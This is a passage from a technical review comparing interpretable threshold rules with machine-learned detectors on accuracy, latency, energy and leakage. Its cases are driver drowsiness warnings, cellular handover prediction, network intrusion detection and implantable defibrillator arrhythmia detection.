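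Euro NCAP partly fills this gap. Its current protocol, from July 2026, awards points for detecting drowsiness above Karolinska level 7, microsleep and sleep, based on the manufacturer's evidence and spot checks by a laboratory. According to Deans and colleagues, Euro NCAP recommended in March 2025 no more than 0.5 false alerts per hour for drowsiness and other impairment, and no more than 0.005 per hour, or one in 200 hours, for sleep. It recommended a sensitivity of 40% for both drowsiness and sleep.

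The recommended amount of test driving for false alerts was only 30 to 100 hours, which is enough to check a limit of one false alert every two hours but not one every 200 hours. Even if a system gave no false alerts, the manufacturer would need about 600 hours of driving to be 95% confident that the true rate was below one every 200 hours. This problem affects every design, but a readable rule helps somewhat because engineers can search ordinary recordings for moments when the closure timer came close to its limit.

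### Whether the paperwork favors readable designs

The regulation is technology-neutral by its own description, but the manufacturer must still give the approval authority and its testing organization a dossier that lists the system's inputs, explains how each measure works, and states the drowsiness threshold. The dossier must also describe the "trigger behavior", the vehicle action that sets off the warning, and present evidence that this action is related to drowsy driving. The manufacturer also supplies a test procedure that should trigger a warning, and the testing organization carries it out. If a run fails, the organization must analyze the root cause and attach the analysis to its report.

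A warning based on a threshold rule is easy to specify, test and debug. Suppose the system warns after a certain number of large steering corrections in ten minutes. The rule itself defines the trigger behavior, and the test is to make that many corrections. If the test fails, there are few possible causes: the driver turned the wheel too little, the sensor misread the angle, or the count was wrong. With an LSTM that reads steering and lane position together, the manufacturer has to find by experiment a maneuver that reliably produces a warning, then argue that it represents what the network responds to in general. If that test fails, replaying the stored inputs does not explain why the network's score stayed too low to trigger a warning.

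The dossier does not exclude the LSTM, though. The regulation does not require a manufacturer to disclose the calculation between the inputs and the threshold, or to show that a person can follow it. One maneuver that works is enough for the test procedure, and the sensitivity requirement is the same for every design. A manufacturer could correctly document a system with dozens of inputs, like the one Mercedes-Benz introduced in 2009, without making its decisions traceable. The public would learn little in any case, because the list of inputs is available only for type approval.

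The paperwork is therefore easier for readable designs, though probably only modestly. The difference is largest when something goes wrong in the official test. A manufacturer could reasonably accept the extra work for a network that catches many more drowsy drivers, but the 40% pass mark gives it little reason to look for one.

The EU's rules on distraction are much more specific. Regulation 2023/2590 has applied to new vehicle types since July 2024 and to all new vehicles since July 2026. It requires a warning when the driver looks down into a defined area, where a phone might be, for 3.5 seconds at 50 kilometers per hour or more, or for 6 seconds at 20 or more. Certain conditions allow another 1.5 seconds. The law itself therefore contains a threshold rule, which an inspector can check by looking down and timing the response. The regulation does not specify how the system works out where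 the driver is looking, so manufacturers can use a neural network for that step. If the network misjudges the driver's gaze, the system can give a false warning or miss a necessary one, even though the rule itself is easy to understand.

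## Two benchmarks that measured time and energy: phone handover and network intrusion

Researchers have measured delay and energy for predicting when a phone will switch cells, and delay for spotting attacks in network traffic, more carefully than most studies of drowsiness detection did. Neither task is life-critical, since a bad prediction might drop a call and a missed attack usually harms data instead of people.

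### The rule that moves a phone between cells

A phone uses one cell of the network at a time, its serving cell, and keeps measuring the signals of neighboring cells. As the phone moves, the network has to hand the connection over to a stronger cell. The standard trigger for this handover, called the A3 rule, is a threshold rule with a timer. Bothe, Saffar and Varshney (2026), in *Energy and Latency First*, a study from Ericsson Research, set it as follows:

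neighbor's signal − 1 dB > serving cell's signal + 2 dB, for 8 readings in a row

The phone takes a reading every 40 milliseconds, and a neighbor must be more than 3 decibels stronger than the serving cell, or about twice as powerful, for 320 milliseconds. If the serving cell measures −95 and a neighbor −91, the timer runs. If the neighbor dips to −92.5 on the sixth reading, the timer starts again.

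Because the rule reacts late, Bothe and colleagues trained models to predict it. Each model receives the last eight readings from 21 cells, 168 numbers in all, and predicts whether the rule will fire within the next eight readings. The prediction has to be ready before the next reading arrives 40 milliseconds later. If it is late, the network falls back on the ordinary rule, and the phone wastes the energy it used on the prediction.

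### Eight models and one deadline

The study compares an LSTM, a small Transformer and a CNN with five other models. One is LightGBM, which adds trees to an ensemble one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones. It received the 168 raw readings plus 79 computed features, such as each cell's average and trend and the serving cell's margin over its strongest neighbor. MiniRocket and catch22 compute general-purpose features for a simple linear classifier. Efficient-HO and Efficient-HO-v2 are small networks included to test whether a compact design can compete.

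Bothe and colleagues first ruled out any model whose slowest prediction in a hundred (its tail latency) took more than 40 milliseconds, then compared the rest on accuracy and energy. They included the time and energy used to compute features, which many studies leave out. For LightGBM, that step takes 44% of the total time.

The table gives the results, with energy in millijoules (mJ) per prediction.

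| Model | F1 | Slowest 1 in 100 (ms) | Energy, nonstop (mJ) | Energy, with pauses (mJ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LightGBM | 0.974 | 0.38 | 1.5 | 4.9 |
| CNN | 0.914 | 1.10 | 15.3 | 16.2 |
| Efficient-HO-v2 | 0.899 | 1.39 | 19.9 | 20.3 |
| MiniRocket | 0.872 | 1.47 | 39.6 | 44.6 |
| Transformer | 0.870 | 0.90 | 10.6 | 14.6 |
| LSTM | 0.785 | 0.73 | 9.5 | 11.7 |
| Efficient-HO | 0.537 | 0.76 | 8.8 | 11.1 |
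| catch22 | 0.371 | 1.98 | no valid reading | 46.9 |

Every model was fast enough to meet the deadline. The slowest, catch22, would still meet it on a processor 20 times slower than the one in the test, and LightGBM would meet it on one 105 times slower.

This weakens the study's broader claim that a benchmark based only on accuracy can put a model that can't be deployed first. Bothe and colleagues set no energy limit that would rule out the CNN, and a ranking by accuracy alone would also have put LightGBM first. The order changes only if a designer considers only neural networks, of which the CNN is the most accurate in the table but uses more energy than the LSTM, Transformer and Efficient-HO.

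The F1 scores also come from data in which about 30% of the windows precede a handover. In the full simulation only about 2% did, because 596 handovers yield at most 5,364 such windows out of roughly 249,000. If LightGBM detects 97.4% of these windows in the balanced data and 97.4% of its alarms are correct, it raises false alarms on about 1.1% of the other windows. With the same rates, about a third of its alarms in the full simulation would be false.

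### Energy between predictions

When the processor made predictions nonstop, the CNN used 10.4 times as much energy as LightGBM. When Bothe and colleagues added pauses between predictions, the ratio fell to 3.3. The processor still draws power while it waits, and it uses about the same amount of energy waiting whichever model it runs. The pauses therefore add a similar amount to both models' energy totals, which brings the ratio closer to 1.

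Suppose a processor makes one prediction every 40 milliseconds and draws 0.1 watts while idle. With either model, it is idle for more than 39 milliseconds each time, which uses about 4 mJ. Adding this to the figures for nonstop prediction gives 5.4 mJ for LightGBM and 19.2 mJ for the CNN, a ratio of 3.5. If the idle processor drew 1 watt, the ratio would fall to 1.3. If the phone would be awake anyway, the idle energy should not be counted as part of the energy used for prediction.

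The 3.3 figure is rough. The test ran ten bursts of 50 predictions with 10-millisecond pauses, rather than spacing predictions 40 milliseconds apart. This meant 0.2 milliseconds of waiting per prediction for every model, so the pauses should have added about the same energy to each. Yet they added 3.5 mJ to LightGBM and 0.9 mJ to the CNN. The measurement was probably too coarse, because Bothe and colleagues estimated power from processor activity every 50 milliseconds, and the whole series of LightGBM bursts would have lasted only about a quarter of a second.

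*Ground-Truthing AI Energy Consumption* (Fischer, 2025) compared software estimates of energy use with readings from a power meter at the wall socket and found errors of up to 40%. One of the tools tested was CodeCarbon, which Bothe and colleagues used to measure training energy. If their estimate for LightGBM were 40% too low and the one for the CNN 40% too high, the CNN would still use 1.4 times as much energy as LightGBM. This gives some reassurance about the comparison, although Fischer tested much larger models, on a workstation.

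On a small chip, the wait between predictions can change which design uses less energy. *Measure the Deployment, Not Just the Model* (2026) compares two networks on a microcontroller, one running at 300 megahertz and the other at 800. The 300-megahertz network used 1.87 mJ more per prediction than the other with predictions every 100 milliseconds, but 3.25 mJ less with predictions every 500 milliseconds. *From Compression to Deployment* (2026) uses a more direct protocol for a tiny recurrent network, measuring the chip separately while it sleeps, runs one step every 20 milliseconds and runs nonstop.

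The difference between the models could matter on a phone. At 25 predictions a second, the figures with pauses come to 0.12 watts for LightGBM and 0.40 watts for the CNN. A 15-watt-hour battery that powered nothing else would last about 121 hours with LightGBM and 37 with the CNN. These figures come from a 36-core server processor, so a phone's chip would give different ones.

### How far the handover result generalizes

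Bothe and colleagues simulated radio signals for 100 vehicles driving through a model of Santa Clara, California, for 100 seconds. They labelled the data by applying the A3 rule to the simulated signals. Anyone who had the next eight readings could use the same rule to get every label right. The models therefore had to forecast the signals and recover a known rule. This differs from predicting when a tired driver will leave the lane, which no known rule determines.

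They expect a similar result wherever three conditions hold:

1. The boundary between the two answers is simple or already known.
2. The sequence is short. With eight readings, a model built to track long histories has little to work with.
3. The device makes one prediction per period and idles in between.

The first condition is plausible. They argue that LightGBM does well because its features come close to stating the A3 rule, but in their own experiment it scored 0.971 on the raw readings alone, only 0.003 lower than with those features. A tree compares one number at a time with a limit, so it cannot directly subtract one cell's signal from another's. Hundreds of trees can approximate the subtraction in small steps, which may be what happened.

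Leakage is another possible explanation. The windows start one reading apart, so neighboring windows share seven of their eight readings. Bothe and colleagues split the windows 70/15/15 into training, validation and test sets with the same balance of labels, but they do not mention keeping windows from one phone or one handover in the same set. If they assigned windows at random, there was a 91% chance that a test window from the middle of a run before a handover had at least one of its two immediate neighbors in the training set. Both a large tree ensemble and a network could benefit from these near-copies, so it is hard to know how the ranking would change without them.

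The experiments on network size are also inconclusive. Widening Efficient-HO-v2 from 1,921 to 58,033 weights raised its F1 from 0.814 to 0.924, above the CNN's score in the main table, and F1 was still rising at the largest size. A larger network might therefore catch up, though it would probably use more energy. Training the smaller Efficient-HO to imitate the CNN did not help.

Another simulation shows that the ranking can depend on how hard the task is. Bartsioka, Giannopoulos and Spantideas (2025), in *Intelligent Dynamic Handover via AI-assisted Signal Quality Prediction in 6G Multi-RAT Networks*, forecast signal quality along random routes. With 17 routes, XGBoost, a tree ensemble similar to LightGBM, had a slightly lower error than an LSTM, but with 35 the LSTM did better. They did not measure energy, so it is unclear whether the LSTM's extra accuracy would justify its energy use.

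### A cheap model that nobody can read

LightGBM uses little energy, but a designer who chooses a tree ensemble like it to save battery does not get a transparent model. The finished model has 16,317 leaves (the endpoints of its trees), which corresponds to 259 trees with 63 leaves each. For every prediction, the program follows one path through each tree and adds up the 259 resulting numbers. An engineer could log all of them after a wrong prediction and still not have a short explanation for the error.

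Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) proved in *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* that decisions made by many trees can be computationally harder to explain than decisions made by one. Suppose an investigator suspects that three readings were enough to trigger an alarm, whatever the other readings were. A computer can check this quickly for a single decision tree. For an ensemble, no method can check it quickly in every case unless P = NP, which most computer scientists consider unlikely. The problem remains hard even when the trees are small, but not when there are only a few of them. These are worst-case results, so explaining a particular alarm from 259 trees may still be easy.

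A single short tree is much easier to trace. Hamdan, Yılmaz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Tree-Based Algorithm for Proactive Handover Prediction in Multi-RAT Cellular Networks*, built one with 18 yes-or-no questions from recordings made on bus trips. One path to an alarm runs through five of them:

- The phone has a measurement of a neighboring cell.
- The neighbor's signal quality is at least −18.5 dB.
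- The serving cell's channel quality index is below 8.5.
- The serving cell's strength has varied by a standard deviation of at least 0.69 dB over the last few seconds.
- Its signal quality has fallen by more than 0.5 dB in the last second.

Of the 62 training examples that followed this path, 54 came shortly before a handover. If the alarm was false, an engineer can check all five conditions by hand.

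The tree had an F1 of 0.642, compared with 0.590 for a simple rule similar to A3. Both are far below LightGBM's 0.974, but the tasks differ. Hamdan and colleagues predicted real cell changes one to three seconds ahead using one reading per second, and they tested the tree on each recording after training it only on the other 15. The tree's lead over the rule is uncertain because the data contain only 167 handovers.

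The tree runs in less than a microsecond on a small processor, but one of its features needs five seconds of readings. As with the drowsiness detectors, waiting for data causes far more delay than computing does.

Bothe and colleagues did not include a threshold rule among their eight models, so their results cannot show how much accuracy a readable detector would lose. One candidate would forecast each cell's signal and apply the A3 rule to the forecast. Hassan, Narayanan and colleagues (2022) had already built a similar system, Prognos, in *Vivisecting Mobility Management in 5G Cellular Networks*. It uses linear regression to forecast signal strengths from recent values and checks whether the forecast meets the network's own trigger conditions. It then compares the resulting sequence of triggers with sequences that have led to handovers before, and an engineer can inspect each step.

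On logs from a commercial network in two American cities, Prognos had F1 scores of 0.92 and 0.94, compared with 0.48 and 0.40 for a gradient-boosted tree ensemble and 0.28 and 0.24 for an LSTM. The comparison was uneven because the LSTM used the phone's location and the ensemble used signal strengths, while Prognos also had the operator's settings and the phone's reports to the network. The testers also walked the same loops repeatedly. Even so, the gap suggests that information about the network's rules helped more than a larger model would have.

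A network can also supply the forecast while the rule makes the decision. In a separate simulation with a 640-millisecond timer, Bothe and colleagues used an LSTM to predict the signals, and the phone switched cells at once if the forecast satisfied A3. This saved an average of 542 milliseconds in the 223 early handovers, and none of them failed. The final decision is readable, but its inputs come from a network, as in a PERCLOS alarm that uses a landmark network.

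### Sequence models for network intrusion

An intrusion detector monitors network traffic for attacks such as password guessing or a flood of requests meant to shut down a server. *Do Transformers Actually Help Intrusion Detection?* (Moczkodan and Ragab, 2026) tested nine models on CIC-IDS2017, a widely used dataset of five days of staged traffic. The dataset contains about 2.8 million flows, each a numerical summary of one exchange between two computers.

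Many earlier detectors on this dataset fed their LSTM or Transformer layer only one flow at a time, which left it no sequence to learn from. Moczkodan and Ragab grouped flows with the same addresses, ports and protocol into conversations and gave the sequence models 20 consecutive flows. They gave a random forest only the last of the 20. They scored the models by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for 13 types of traffic, so that a rare attack counts as much as ordinary browsing.

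Most conversations are shorter than 20 flows, and about 73% of the windows needed padding to reach full length. The usual method repeats the last flow. Moczkodan and Ragab also tried padding with zeros that the network was made to ignore. The random forest needs no padding, so its entry in that column is blank.

| Model | Random split, repeated flows | Random split, masked zeros | Conversations kept apart, masked zeros | Average delay per window (ms) |
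|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random forest | 0.77 | – | 0.78 | 0.27 (CPU) |
| LSTM | 0.78 | 0.76 | 0.75 | 0.13 (GPU) |
| 1D-CNN | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.73 | 0.09 (GPU) |
| CNN-Transformer | 0.78 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 1.73 (GPU) |

In the usual test, with a random split and repeated flows, the forest, the LSTM and the CNN-Transformer are practically tied, but the LSTM runs 13 times faster than the CNN-Transformer. Transformers may not be slow in general, since the one in the handover study was only slightly slower than the LSTM. Moczkodan and Ragab attribute the slowness to comparing every flow with every other, but their measured delay grew roughly in proportion to the number of flows, not to its square. The CNN that processes each flow before it reaches the Transformer may account for much of the time.

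The forest's delay is not comparable with the networks' delays, because the forest ran on an ordinary processor and the networks ran on an A100, a powerful data-center GPU. The networks also processed windows in batches of 128. If the reported delay per window is the batch time divided by 128, a whole batch took about 17 milliseconds with the LSTM and 221 with the CNN-Transformer. The delay could be very different in a live detector that has to classify one window at a time. The study reports only average delays and no energy figures, so it is less useful than the handover study for judging how much time and energy real-time detection takes.

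### Keeping related traffic out of the test

To prevent leakage between overlapping windows, Moczkodan and Ragab also ran a test that assigned each whole conversation to either the training set or the test set. The CNN-Transformer's score fell from 0.78 to 0.55, but a change in padding made at the same time explains the drop. With masked zeros, the model had already scored only 0.53 on the random split.

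The repeated flows probably gave the Transformer a shortcut, since the number of copies indicates how long a conversation was. On the 27% of windows that needed no padding, it scored highest of the sequence models, at 0.89 against 0.85 for the LSTM. That subset covers only nine traffic types and still uses the random split. The result suggests that a Transformer can use full sequences well, but this dataset has few of them.

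The LSTM's average score fell by only 0.02 between the first test and the one with separate conversations, but its sensitivity to traffic from bots (infected computers under an attacker's control) dropped from 80% to 22%. The random forest became slightly better at detecting bots. Bot conversations rarely contain 20 flows, so the new padding may also have contributed to the LSTM's drop.

False-alarm rates changed even more. On the first test, the CNN-Transformer's rate was 0.04% and the forest's was 0.16%, so an operator relying on that test would have chosen the CNN-Transformer to limit false alarms. On the second test, the CNN-Transformer's rate rose to 2.7%, while the forest's fell to 0.14%. Out of a million harmless windows, the second-test rates would mean about 27,000 false alarms from the CNN-Transformer and 1,400 from the forest.

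Leakage can matter much more on other data. In *Unmasking Shortcut Learning in IoT Intrusion Detection* (2026), a LightGBM detector caught 81% of attack traffic when training and test data came from separate captures, and 93% when a random split mixed them. Its macro-F1 hardly changed, so that score alone would not have revealed the problem. *ICS Cybersecurity Datasets* (2026), a review of data from industrial control systems, adds that leakage inflates scores more when a detector uses longer windows. A random split may therefore favor sequence models over models that use data from a single moment.

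Even when the training and test sets share no conversations, they still contain the same kinds of attack. Zaro (2026), in *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization*, used a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017 to test models on later traffic and on unfamiliar attacks. Each model classified single flows, with its alarm limit set for a 1% false-alarm rate. On later traffic with familiar attacks, a random forest caught 99.5%, XGBoost 99.8% and a CNN 96.2%, although false alarms rose to about 1.5%. Zaro then removed one family of attacks at a time from the training data and tested the models on that family. The forest caught an average of 76%, XGBoost 40% and the CNN 26%. The forest and XGBoost are both tree ensembles and scored almost equally on familiar attacks, so an operator could not have predicted from their design or those scores that XGBoost would miss most of the new ones.

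## Implanted defibrillators

An implantable cardioverter-defibrillator, or ICD, sits under the skin of the upper chest, with one or more wires (leads) running to the heart. It monitors the heartbeat for years and must determine within seconds whether a fast rhythm is deadly. The dangerous rhythms start in the ventricles, the heart's lower chambers. In ventricular tachycardia the ventricles may beat too fast to pump enough blood, and in ventricular fibrillation they quiver and pump almost none. Supraventricular tachycardias, which start above the ventricles, can be just as fast but are rarely fatal. An ICD should not treat them, because a shock is painful and can itself disturb the heart's rhythm.

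Replacing an implanted defibrillator's battery requires surgery. Jia, Li and colleagues (2023), in *TinyML Design Contest for Life-Threatening Ventricular Arrhythmia Detection*, give a typical required lifetime of five to eight years and a current of 10 to 100 microamperes for detection. At roughly 3 volts, that current corresponds to 30 to 300 microwatts. The car computer that ran Xie and Xiao's fatigue detector had a power budget of 30 watts, at least 100,000 times as much.

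### Rate, duration and discriminators

ICDs make this decision with threshold rules. Zanker, Schuster and colleagues (2016), who worked for Boston Scientific, describe the company's rules in *Tachycardia detection in ICDs by Boston Scientific*. The device measures the interval between ventricular beats and compares it with the limits of up to three rate zones. A doctor might start a tachycardia zone at 170 beats per minute (intervals under 353 milliseconds) and a fibrillation zone at 200 (under 300 milliseconds).

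For each zone, the device keeps the ten latest intervals. When eight of the ten are fast, a timer starts. It keeps running as long as at least six of the ten are fast and otherwise resets to zero, so one missed beat doesn't restart the count as a single dip did in the fan rule. If the latest interval is still fast when the timer runs out, the device checks its discriminators, which are tests for harmless rhythms:

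- **Onset** measures how abruptly the rate rose.
- **Stability** measures how much the intervals vary. A typical limit is 30 milliseconds in a device with a lead in the ventricle only.
- **Beat shape** compares the electrical signal of each beat with a stored template of the patient's normal beat. The default limit is a 94% match, and a lower match points to ventricular tachycardia.

| Fast rhythm | Onset | Intervals | Beat shape | Needs treatment |
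|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ventricular tachycardia | Sudden | Regular | Abnormal | Yes |
| Normal response to exercise | Gradual | Regular | Normal | No |
| Atrial fibrillation | Often sudden | Irregular | Usually normal | No |
| Other supraventricular tachycardia | Often sudden | Regular | Usually normal | No |

Onset and stability are not enough, as the last row shows. A supraventricular tachycardia can start suddenly and stay regular, and then only the beat shape distinguishes it from the deadly rhythm. A dual-chamber ICD also senses the atria, the upper chambers. If the ventricles are beating faster than the atria, the rhythm must come from the ventricles, and this overrides any discriminator that would withhold treatment. Doctors can also set a backup timer that starts treatment if a fast rhythm lasts too long, whatever the discriminators show.

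### One episode, from the first fast beat to the shock

Suppose a patient's ICD has the two zones above, a 2.5-second timer in the tachycardia zone, and the beat-shape limit set to 94%. The heart is beating 75 times per minute when ventricular tachycardia raises the rate to 185, or one beat every 324 milliseconds.

1. After three fast intervals, the device prepares for a possible episode.
2. After eight, 2.6 seconds into the episode, eight of the last ten intervals are fast and the timer starts. The fibrillation zone counts none of them, because 324 is above its limit of 300.
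3. The timer runs out at the sixteenth fast interval, 5.2 seconds into the episode.
4. The beats match the template by only 61%, so the device classifies the rhythm as ventricular tachycardia.
5. It paces the heart with a short burst of rapid pulses, which often ends this rhythm painlessly. Here the burst fails.
6. The device charges its capacitor, confirms that the fast rhythm has continued and delivers the shock.

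The ICD stores the electrical signals from around the start of the episode, the end of the timer and the treatment, and labels each beat with its classification. A doctor can see the match score and measure the intervals on the screen with electronic calipers.

The same patient might later get a shock for a supraventricular tachycardia because the recorded match was 91%, three points below the limit for the beat-shape test. Zanker and colleagues recommend setting the limit at the highest value that is below the scores of the patient's supraventricular episodes and above those of the ventricular ones. With scores of 91% and 61%, the doctor can lower the limit to 90%, which would have prevented the wrong shock and still allowed the right one. If the patient's ventricular tachycardia had scored 93%, no limit would separate the two rhythms, and the doctor would need to change another setting.

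Jia and colleagues count hundreds of programmable parameters that can affect the decision, and note that tuning them requires expertise and frequent visits. They see this as a reason to use learned detection, which could spare doctors much of the tuning.

### How often ICDs shock wrongly

Doctors call a shock for a harmless rhythm or a misread signal "inappropriate". Newell, Callaway and colleagues (2024), in *Implementation of Machine Learning to Improve Implantable Cardioverter-Defibrillator Detection Algorithms*, cite two large studies. In PainFree SST, 3.4% of patients with a single-chamber device had inappropriate therapy within a year, and 115 of 804 shock episodes across all device types (14%) were inappropriate. In UNTOUCHED, which tested a device with its lead under the skin instead of inside the heart, the yearly figure was similar (3.1% of patients), but 88 of 152 shocks (58%)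 were inappropriate. As with the fan's alarms, the share of shocks that are inappropriate depends heavily on how many real emergencies the patients have, so it is a poor way to compare detectors.

A newer design places the lead behind the breastbone, outside the heart. *Performance and Safety of the Extravascular Implantable Cardioverter Defibrillator Through Long-Term Follow-Up* reports inappropriate shocks in 9.8% of patients after one year and 17.5% after three. In 51% of these episodes, the device had wrongly counted the atria's electrical signal as ventricular beats. When researchers ran a revised algorithm on the study's recordings, it cut the inappropriate shock rate by 29% without reducing sensitivity.

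Inappropriate shocks may also be dangerous. *Optimal Timing of Cardioverter-Defibrillator Implantation in Patients with Left Ventricular Dysfunction* describes an analysis of the MADIT II trial in which receiving inappropriate shocks was associated with twice the risk of death. Atrial fibrillation and other supraventricular rhythms caused over 80% of these shocks, so some of the extra deaths may be due to the illness underlying the rhythm rather than the shock.

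### What changing two numbers achieved

Doctors once set defibrillators with low rate limits and short delays because they feared that any wait could be fatal. The MADIT-RIT trial tested this belief by randomly assigning 1,500 patients to three groups. The table shows how long a fast rhythm had to last before treatment in each group.

| Group | 170–199 beats/min | 200–249 beats/min | 250 or more |
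|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional | 2.5 s | 1 s | 1 s |
| High rate | No treatment | 2.5 s | 2.5 s |
| Long delay | 60 s | 12 s | 2.5 s |

Compared with conventional settings, the high-rate settings reduced the risk of inappropriate therapy by 79% and of death by 55%, according to the hazard ratios in *Optimal Strategies to Reduce Inappropriate Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Shocks*. The long delay also helped, partly because many ventricular tachycardias stop on their own if the device waits. Another trial, ADVANCE III, compared a count of 18 fast intervals out of 24 with 30 out of 40. At 200 beats per minute, 30 intervals take 9 seconds and 18 take 5.4. The longer count led to fewer inappropriate shocks, and patients did not faint more often.

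These settings are now more widely used. Patients in *A Cumulative Electrical Risk Score Is Associated with Appropriate ICD Therapy* had devices from three manufacturers, all set to require 30 of 40 intervals at rates above 200 beats per minute. *Reducing inappropriate and unnecessary implantable cardioverter-defibrillator therapy* reports a 7% rate of inappropriate shocks over four years with modern programming.

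The trials tested limits and delays that doctors could already set, so doctors could apply the results to devices already implanted. *Outcomes Following Standardized Implantable Cardioverter-defibrillator Reprogramming* notes that patients who already have a device far outnumber those who get a new one each year. The ability to reprogram existing devices is the strongest practical argument for readable rules in ICDs, though it applies mainly to the rate limit and the timer, because a neural network could replace the discriminators and leave both settings in place.

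High limits do not suit everyone. MADIT-RIT included only patients who had never had a dangerous ventricular rhythm. Zanker and colleagues advise a limit at least 10 beats per minute below any known rhythm that needs treatment, so a patient with ventricular tachycardia at 185 would have a limit of 175 or lower. *The Defibrillation Conundrum* describes a registry of more than 500 patients whose devices treated only rhythms above 220. Inappropriate therapy fell to 2% of patients a year and no deaths were attributed to the settings, but 1.9% of patients had symptoms from slower ventricular rhythms that went untreated.

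### Does a second lead help?

Sensing the atria gives an ICD more information, but it also adds a signal that can fail. *Head-to-Head Comparison of Single- Versus Dual-Chamber ICD Discriminators for Tachyarrhythmia Detection* (Gausz, Fodor and colleagues, 2025) followed 557 patients with Biotronik devices for a median of 2.4 years. Inappropriate therapy, either pacing or a shock, occurred in 4 of the 124 patients with single-chamber discriminators (3.2%) and 19 of the 433 with dual-chamber ones (4.4%).

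Gausz and colleagues conclude that the single-chamber method is non-inferior, but 23 cases are too few to establish this. The hazard ratio was 1.17 (95% confidence interval 0.39 to 3.45), so the risk with the single-chamber method could be less than half or more than three times the risk with the other method. Doctors chose the method for each patient, and atrial fibrillation was much more common in the single-chamber group.

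The study is better evidence on attribution. Specialists reviewed the stored recordings and found a specific cause in 21 of the 23 cases.

| Cause of the inappropriate therapy | Single-chamber | Dual-chamber |
|---|---|---|
| The device failed to sense atrial beats | – | 10 |
| Atrial beats fell in a period when the device ignores them | – | 2 |
| A harmless regular rhythm met the sudden-onset test | 1 | 6 |
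| Atrial fibrillation met the onset and stability tests | 2 | – |
| Other | 1 | 1 |

Each cause suggests a different remedy. When a device misses atrial beats, it registers the ventricles as faster than the atria and treats the patient. Doctors switched one such patient to single-chamber discrimination, which ignores the atrial signal. Biotronik shortened the period in which beats are ignored from 75 to 25 milliseconds at high ventricular rates. The beat-shape test was not available in the three single-chamber cases with a known cause, and a device with the test might have withheld treatment.

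In the cases of missed atrial beats, the device's log could show that the ventricular count exceeded the atrial count, but a specialist had to look at the raw signal to see that the device had missed some. Newell and colleagues describe this review as a time-consuming burden on doctors and propose that a computer do it.

### A contest for tiny detectors

Jia and colleagues organized a contest in 2022 to find out whether learned detectors could run on hardware small enough for an ICD. More than 150 teams entered. The data were over 38,000 five-second recordings from 90 patients, each taken from a single lead in the right ventricle and containing 1,250 measurements. Cardiologists had labeled the rhythms. The task was to separate three deadly ventricular rhythms from five other types, including normal rhythm, atrial fibrillation and supraventricular tachycardia. To prevent leakage, the organizers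 put all of a patient's recordings in either the training set or the test set.

All designs ran on the same $11 board, with an 80-megahertz processor and 256 kibibytes (KiB) of storage for the program. The score was

100F + 20 × (1 − (L − 1)/199) + 20 × (1 − (M − 5)/251)

where L is the average delay in milliseconds and M is the storage used in KiB. F is the F-beta score, 5PS/(4P + S), in which S is the sensitivity and P is the share of alarms that are real. This version gives more weight to sensitivity than the ordinary F1 does, because a missed arrhythmia can kill.

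Of the top 40 teams, 36 used CNNs with no recurrent part. The winning team had an F-beta of 0.972 and 135.4 points in total. Its network slid three filters, each covering about a third of a second, along the recording and passed the results through two small layers. That takes roughly 12,000 multiplications per recording, fewer than the fan's LSTM needed for a single reading.

A threshold rule took third place. It counted peaks higher than 2.095 times the recording's standard deviation and raised an alarm if there were ten or more in five seconds, which is about 120 beats per minute. It ran in 0.22 milliseconds and used 11.18 KiB of memory. Its total score implies an F-beta of about 0.93.

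The rule's weakness was supraventricular tachycardia, where it was right only about 50% of the time. The CNN with the highest F-beta, 0.978, was right on 92.3% of those recordings. This advantage matters because these rhythms cause many inappropriate shocks, but the rule counted peaks without testing regularity or beat shape. It also could not have used the onset test, because each recording contained only one rhythm and so did not show an arrhythmia starting. Jia and colleagues suggest that the best designs match or beat industry practice, but the contest did not include any manufacturer's algorithm.

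### Later networks and the power they need

Hwang, So and colleagues (2024), in *An Efficient Ventricular Arrhythmias Detection on Microcontrollers with Optimized 1D CNN*, reached an F-beta of 0.993 with 24.3 KiB of memory and a delay of 2.6 milliseconds. That result would earn 137.6 points under the contest's formula, more than the winner scored. However, the organizers kept their final test data private, so the two scores may come from different recordings.

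Not all networks do this well. In *An Embedding Multitask Neural Network for Efficient Arrhythmia Detection*, Silva, Negrão and colleagues trained a CNN on the contest's data to recognize arrhythmias and estimate the interval between beats at the same time. It took 60 milliseconds on the same type of board, missed 211 of 2,389 dangerous recordings and raised 188 false alarms. They report an F-beta of 0.88, but their error counts give 0.91, and both are below the peak-counting rule's score.

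The contest's figures allow an estimate of energy use, which it did not score. The board draws about 30 milliwatts when working, so the network's 2.6-millisecond decision uses about 78 microjoules and the rule's peak count uses about 7. With one decision every five seconds, the network averages 16 microwatts and the rule 1.3. Both averages fit within an ICD's 30 to 300 microwatts, but the board draws 1,500 microwatts even when idle. As with the phone's processor, the power used between decisions matters more than the choice of model.

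A cascade would further reduce the network's share of power use. The ICD could count beats with its existing rule and run the network only when the heart rate was high. Even at 1,000 decisions a day, the network would use less than 1 microwatt on average.

A custom chip can cut the power used between decisions. Qin, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *A 10.60 μW 150 GOPS Mixed-Bit-Width Sparse CNN Accelerator*, built one that runs an eight-layer CNN on an average of 10.6 microwatts and takes 35 microseconds to process each two-second recording. These results refute the claim that neural networks in general use too much power for an ICD, but they cover only small CNNs, not LSTMs or Transformers.

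The chip's accuracy is less certain than its speed. It classified 92.35% of single recordings correctly and reached 99.95% only by voting over six recordings, which takes about 12 seconds if they are consecutive. If errors in the six recordings were unrelated, at least four would be correct 99.25% of the time and at least three 99.95% of the time. The reported accuracy therefore requires the errors to be almost unrelated, but a network that misclassifies an unusual beat shape once will probably do so again a few seconds later.

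### What the networks have yet to prove

The contest's test set came from about 14 patients. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that signals with the same label differ in shape from person to person, and call for a measure of how evenly a detector works across patients. Hwang and colleagues report a generalization score of 0.9375. This is noticeably lower than their F-beta, but the two scores measure different things.

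Neighboring recordings also start only 0.6 seconds apart and share 88% of their measurements, so all 38,000 cover about six hours of heartbeat, or roughly four minutes per patient. An ICD that decides every five seconds makes 6.3 million decisions a year. Even zero false alarms on 8,000 independent harmless recordings would show with 95% confidence only that the false-alarm rate was below about 1 in 2,700, which allows more than 2,300 false alarms a year. Most of the ICD's decisions would concern a slow, normal heartbeat, and a heart-rate limit would screen these out. The remaining cases are the hard ones, and few patients in the contest's data could supply them.

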